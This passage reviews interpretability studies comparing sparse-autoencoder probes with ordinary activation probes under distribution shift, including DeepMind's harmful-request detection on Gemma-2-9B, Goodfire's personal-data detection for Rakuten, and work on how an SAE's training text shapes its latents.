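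Each concept covers several kinds of conversation. For example, a reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing without a good reason or by contradicting a document the user supplied. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind and tested them on the others, first within the generated text and then within real datasets.

| Concept | AUC on other kinds, generated text | AUC on other kinds, real datasets |
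|---|---|---|
| The situation is high-stakes | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| The reply could injure someone | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| The reply follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The concepts rank the same way in both columns, but the probes transferred better within the generated text. A researcher who checked transfer only on such text would overestimate how well the probes transfer. The generated text may make transfer easier because a single model writes all the kinds of conversation in a set and gives them a similar style. A shortage of real examples probably doesn't explain the high-stakes gap, since there were 1,908 real conversations and only 600 in each generated set.

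More text helps only if it covers the right kinds of conversation. Generated conversations of the other kinds gave 95% of the full set's improvement for the high-stakes concept, but only about two-thirds for instruction following.

When the generating model received only a general description of instruction following, the probe reached an average AUC of 0.71 with 590 examples. The same type of probe reached 0.98 when trained on the real test datasets and scored on held-out examples. The activations therefore contained the information, and the generated text caused the lower score.

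### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs make probes more reliable under such a shift. They expected a probe that uses only a few latents to pick up fewer misleading cues. The task was to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, including jailbreaks, which are worded to trick a model into complying.

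| | Familiar text | Shifted text |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench for harmful requests, Alpaca for harmless ones | AdvBench for harmful requests, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including role-play and a string of adversarial text | Two others |
| Changes that make a harmful request harmless | Ask the model to count its words, or to ignore it in a list | Ask the model to repeat it in capitals, or to find synonyms for its key words |
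| Size | 4,046 training and 1,014 validation examples | 3,850 examples |

A linear probe on the whole activation had an AUC of 1.0 on the familiar text and about 0.999 on the shifted text. Probes on a single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents were nearly perfect on the familiar text but clearly worse on the shifted text, the opposite of what the team expected from a good SAE.

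The limit on the number of latents doesn't fully explain this. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, which uses every active latent. This probe scored less than 0.002 below a probe on the original activation on familiar text, but 0.048 below it on shifted text. The SAE had discarded information that helps the probe mainly on shifted text.

The SAEs' training data was partly responsible. The published SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user messages, without the model's replies. Fine-tuning them on real chats closed about half the gap between the SAE probes and the ordinary probe. It helped the reconstruction less, reducing its loss on shifted text from 0.048 to 0.039. Training new SAEs entirely on chats worked about as well as fine-tuning, and adding the harmful requests from the probe's dataset to the SAEs' training data made no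 clear difference.

The SAEs helped the researchers find faults in the dataset. One of the latents that best separated the two classes responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, as in the worked example. Other formatting, such as brackets at the end of a request, also predicted the label. The researchers removed these differences before the final comparison, which probably made the ordinary probe more reliable too. Part of the ordinary probe's success may therefore be due to the SAE, although the 113-dataset study showed that ordinary probes can expose similar faults.

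Smith and colleagues list possible explanations for the SAE probes' poor results. The model may not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few simple concepts, or the SAE may have missed some of those concepts. The SAE may also represent misleading cues as cleanly as useful ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents would not stop it from relying on the misleading cues.

After the study, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They write that the probing results alone would not have justified this change, but other groups had also reported failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behavior, and thought others should keep studying the limitations of SAEs.

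### Whether a person may choose the latents

Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in comments on the post that the experiment does not test whether SAEs find a model's concepts. Even if an SAE had found every concept perfectly, he would not necessarily expect a probe on a few latents to handle a shift much better than an ordinary probe. He thinks a fair test would let a person choose which latents the probe may use by reading their descriptions.

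This would help in the worked example, where a person could exclude the command latent without having to find harmful questions or harmless commands. Marks and his coauthors had used this approach on a classifier that predicted people's professions partly from their gender. They removed the influence of gender by deleting the latents related to it, without needing examples labeled by gender. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought. He still expects the approach to help when researchers can't collect data that separates two cues. Another commenter doubted that researchers would often be unable to collect such data if they put in enough effort.

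A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap is still evidence against SAEs. People need to detect harmful intent, and an ordinary probe can find it. A small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests either that the model has no concept of harmful intent or that the SAE failed to find it.

The study does not settle Marks's point, because the researchers used the latents to correct the data and did not test a probe whose latents a person had chosen. On two datasets in the 113-dataset study, removing seemingly irrelevant latents recovered little of the accuracy lost to a shift.

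### Goodfire's test on personal data

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports a better result for SAEs. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. All the training messages were synthetic, to protect users' privacy.

The probes used activations from Llama-3.1-8B and labeled each token separately. The main SAE had 32,768 latents, and its training text was in English and Japanese. Goodfire compared several methods:

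- a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the SAE latents
- XGBoost and a random forest on the raw activations
- attention probes, which learn which tokens to weigh most, on either the latents or the raw activations
- DeBERTa, a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task

Goodfire tested them on synthetic messages like those in training, on a mixture that included closer imitations of Rakuten's messages, and on real messages from users. The main measure was recall, because missing a personal detail was the most serious error.

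The SAE probe kept considerably more of its recall on real messages than the probes on raw activations did. The attention probes came closer to the SAE probe but still did worse. DeBERTa found as many details as the SAE probe when the predicted boundaries had to be exact, and more when marking at least half of a detail counted.

The SAE probe ranked above the raw-activation probe, the reverse of DeepMind's result, but the shift to real messages did not cause the reversal. The SAE probe was already ahead on the synthetic messages in Japanese and in the two languages combined, and real messages increased its lead. On English alone, it had no advantage even on the synthetic messages. The comparison between languages is imprecise because it used different SAEs, and a different version of Llama for Japanese.

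Goodfire sells interpretability technology, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Rakuten has deployed the SAE probe, which shows that the probe was good enough to use, but outside researchers can't easily repeat the test because the real messages are private. Goodfire does report unfavorable details, such as DeBERTa's better score and the lack of an advantage in English.

The choice of classifiers may have favored the SAE. A decision tree usually splits the data on one number at a time. That suits latents, which may each correspond to a concept, better than the raw dimensions of an activation. Goodfire also tried logistic regression on the raw activations but chose XGBoost because it performed better. If Goodfire compared them on synthetic messages, it may have rejected logistic regression even though it would have done better on real ones.

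### The text an SAE learns from

Goodfire trained its SAE on both of the languages it would be used on, and DeepMind's SAEs improved after training on chats. Other studies have varied the SAE's training text more directly. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 50 million tokens of only medical questions and answers. At similar widths and L0 values, these SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs trained on general text. The medical SAEs' latents included one for infectious mononucleosis.

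A dictionary of limited size can represent medicine in more detail if it does not also have to cover other subjects. But about 94% of the examples came from one collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and O'Neill and colleagues put all the text into a uniform layout. The SAEs may have gained part of their advantage by learning this layout. Testing them on doctors' notes would show how much of the advantage remains on other medical text.

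In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on text that the language model had generated without a prompt. They expected this text to be closer than outside text to what the model had learned. To test this, they trained pairs of SAEs from different random seeds and counted the latents each pair shared.

For Pythia-2.8B, SAEs trained on the model's own text shared 29% of their latents, compared with 13% to 22% for three collections of instructions and replies. For Pythia-1.4B, the model's own text clearly outperformed only one of the three. Ordinary web text did better still. For each of five other models, at least one of two web collections produced more shared latents than the model's own text.

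The ranking changed when Cho and colleagues used the SAEs to classify text. The SAEs trained on a model's own text beat those trained on web text in 12 of 18 combinations of model and task. So the training text that made latents most reproducible often didn't make them most useful for classification. These results come from only two seeds per setting.

How researchers sample the text can produce a similar conflict. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that random sampling is better for reconstruction and for editing the model's behavior, while choosing examples for their diversity gives more weight to large activations and often improves automated interpretation scores.

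Showing that different text produces different latents is harder. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares an SAE trained on 100 million tokens from one collection with another trained on 8.2 billion tokens from a different one. The two SAEs also had different limits on active latents, so any difference between them could come from the text, the amount of training data or the limit. Such comparisons also need a baseline of SAEs trained on identical data, because Paulo and Belrose found that even these share well under half of their latents.

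### Why the studies disagree about SAE probes

The studies by DeepMind and Goodfire differ in almost every part of the setup:

| | DeepMind | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe labels | A whole request | Each token |
| Shift | New datasets and jailbreaks | Synthetic messages to real ones |
| Latents the SAE probe can use | 1 to 50 | All 32,768 |
| Classifier on raw activations | Linear | Decision trees or attention |
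| Raw-activation probe after the shift | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse |
| Better method after the shift | Raw activations | SAE latents |

DeepMind's ordinary probe was so accurate that an SAE could at best have matched it. Goodfire's raw-activation probes lost accuracy on real messages, so the SAE could outperform them. The results therefore disagree partly because of how well the baseline keeps its accuracy when the data shifts. In the 113-dataset study, logistic regression also beat an SAE probe on shifted data.

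The number of latents may matter too. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) also found that SAE probes outperformed raw-activation probes, in tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its SAE probes worked best with about 1,000 latents, far more than DeepMind's probes used. OpenAI had also fine-tuned the SAE on 7.7 billion tokens of chats. The probes took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, but the 113-dataset study found that much of the advantage of such probes disappears when the baseline also uses the whole text well.

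Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes only when computing power is limited. Otherwise they prefer to ask the model a question about the text, such as whether it contains violence, and probe the raw activations after the question. This method needed less training data and generalized well.

Goodfire suggests four reasons why its result differs from earlier ones. Its shift may have been larger, its SAE had fewer latents relative to the size of the activation, its probes labeled single tokens, and much of its text was Japanese. The lack of an advantage in English fits the last explanation. A smaller SAE could also help, because absorption tends to be worse in wide SAEs. Goodfire did not vary these factors one at a time, so it doesn't know which ones mattered.

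Ordinary probes can also fail. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* argues on theoretical grounds that when a model stores more features than it has dimensions, a linear rule that works on the features may have no linear equivalent on the activations. A probe can therefore fail on new combinations of familiar features. In image models, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that SAE latents worked better on shifted data than the original activations did.

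Ordinary probes and sparse autoencoder latents can each outperform the other, even when the model and training data stay the same. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma 2 to tell whether a question can be answered from the text supplied, using data from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions. On SQuAD questions not used in training, the ordinary probe was about 90% accurate and the best single latents about 80%.

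Results on other datasets were mixed. At layer 31, a few latents matched the ordinary probe on similar questions about short passages. Some also did reasonably well on questions about whether the model knew a celebrity's age, where the ordinary probe did badly. Both methods did well on equations with missing values, but the latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on new data the combination did no better than the best single latent.

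At layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues found latents that worked well on the equations, celebrities and yes-or-no questions, but training on SQuAD had not selected them. They conclude that the usual way of choosing latents can fail even when the SAE contains good ones. But someone working with unfamiliar text has no labels to find those latents. There are also about 131,000 latents to choose from, so a few may fit any one dataset by chance.
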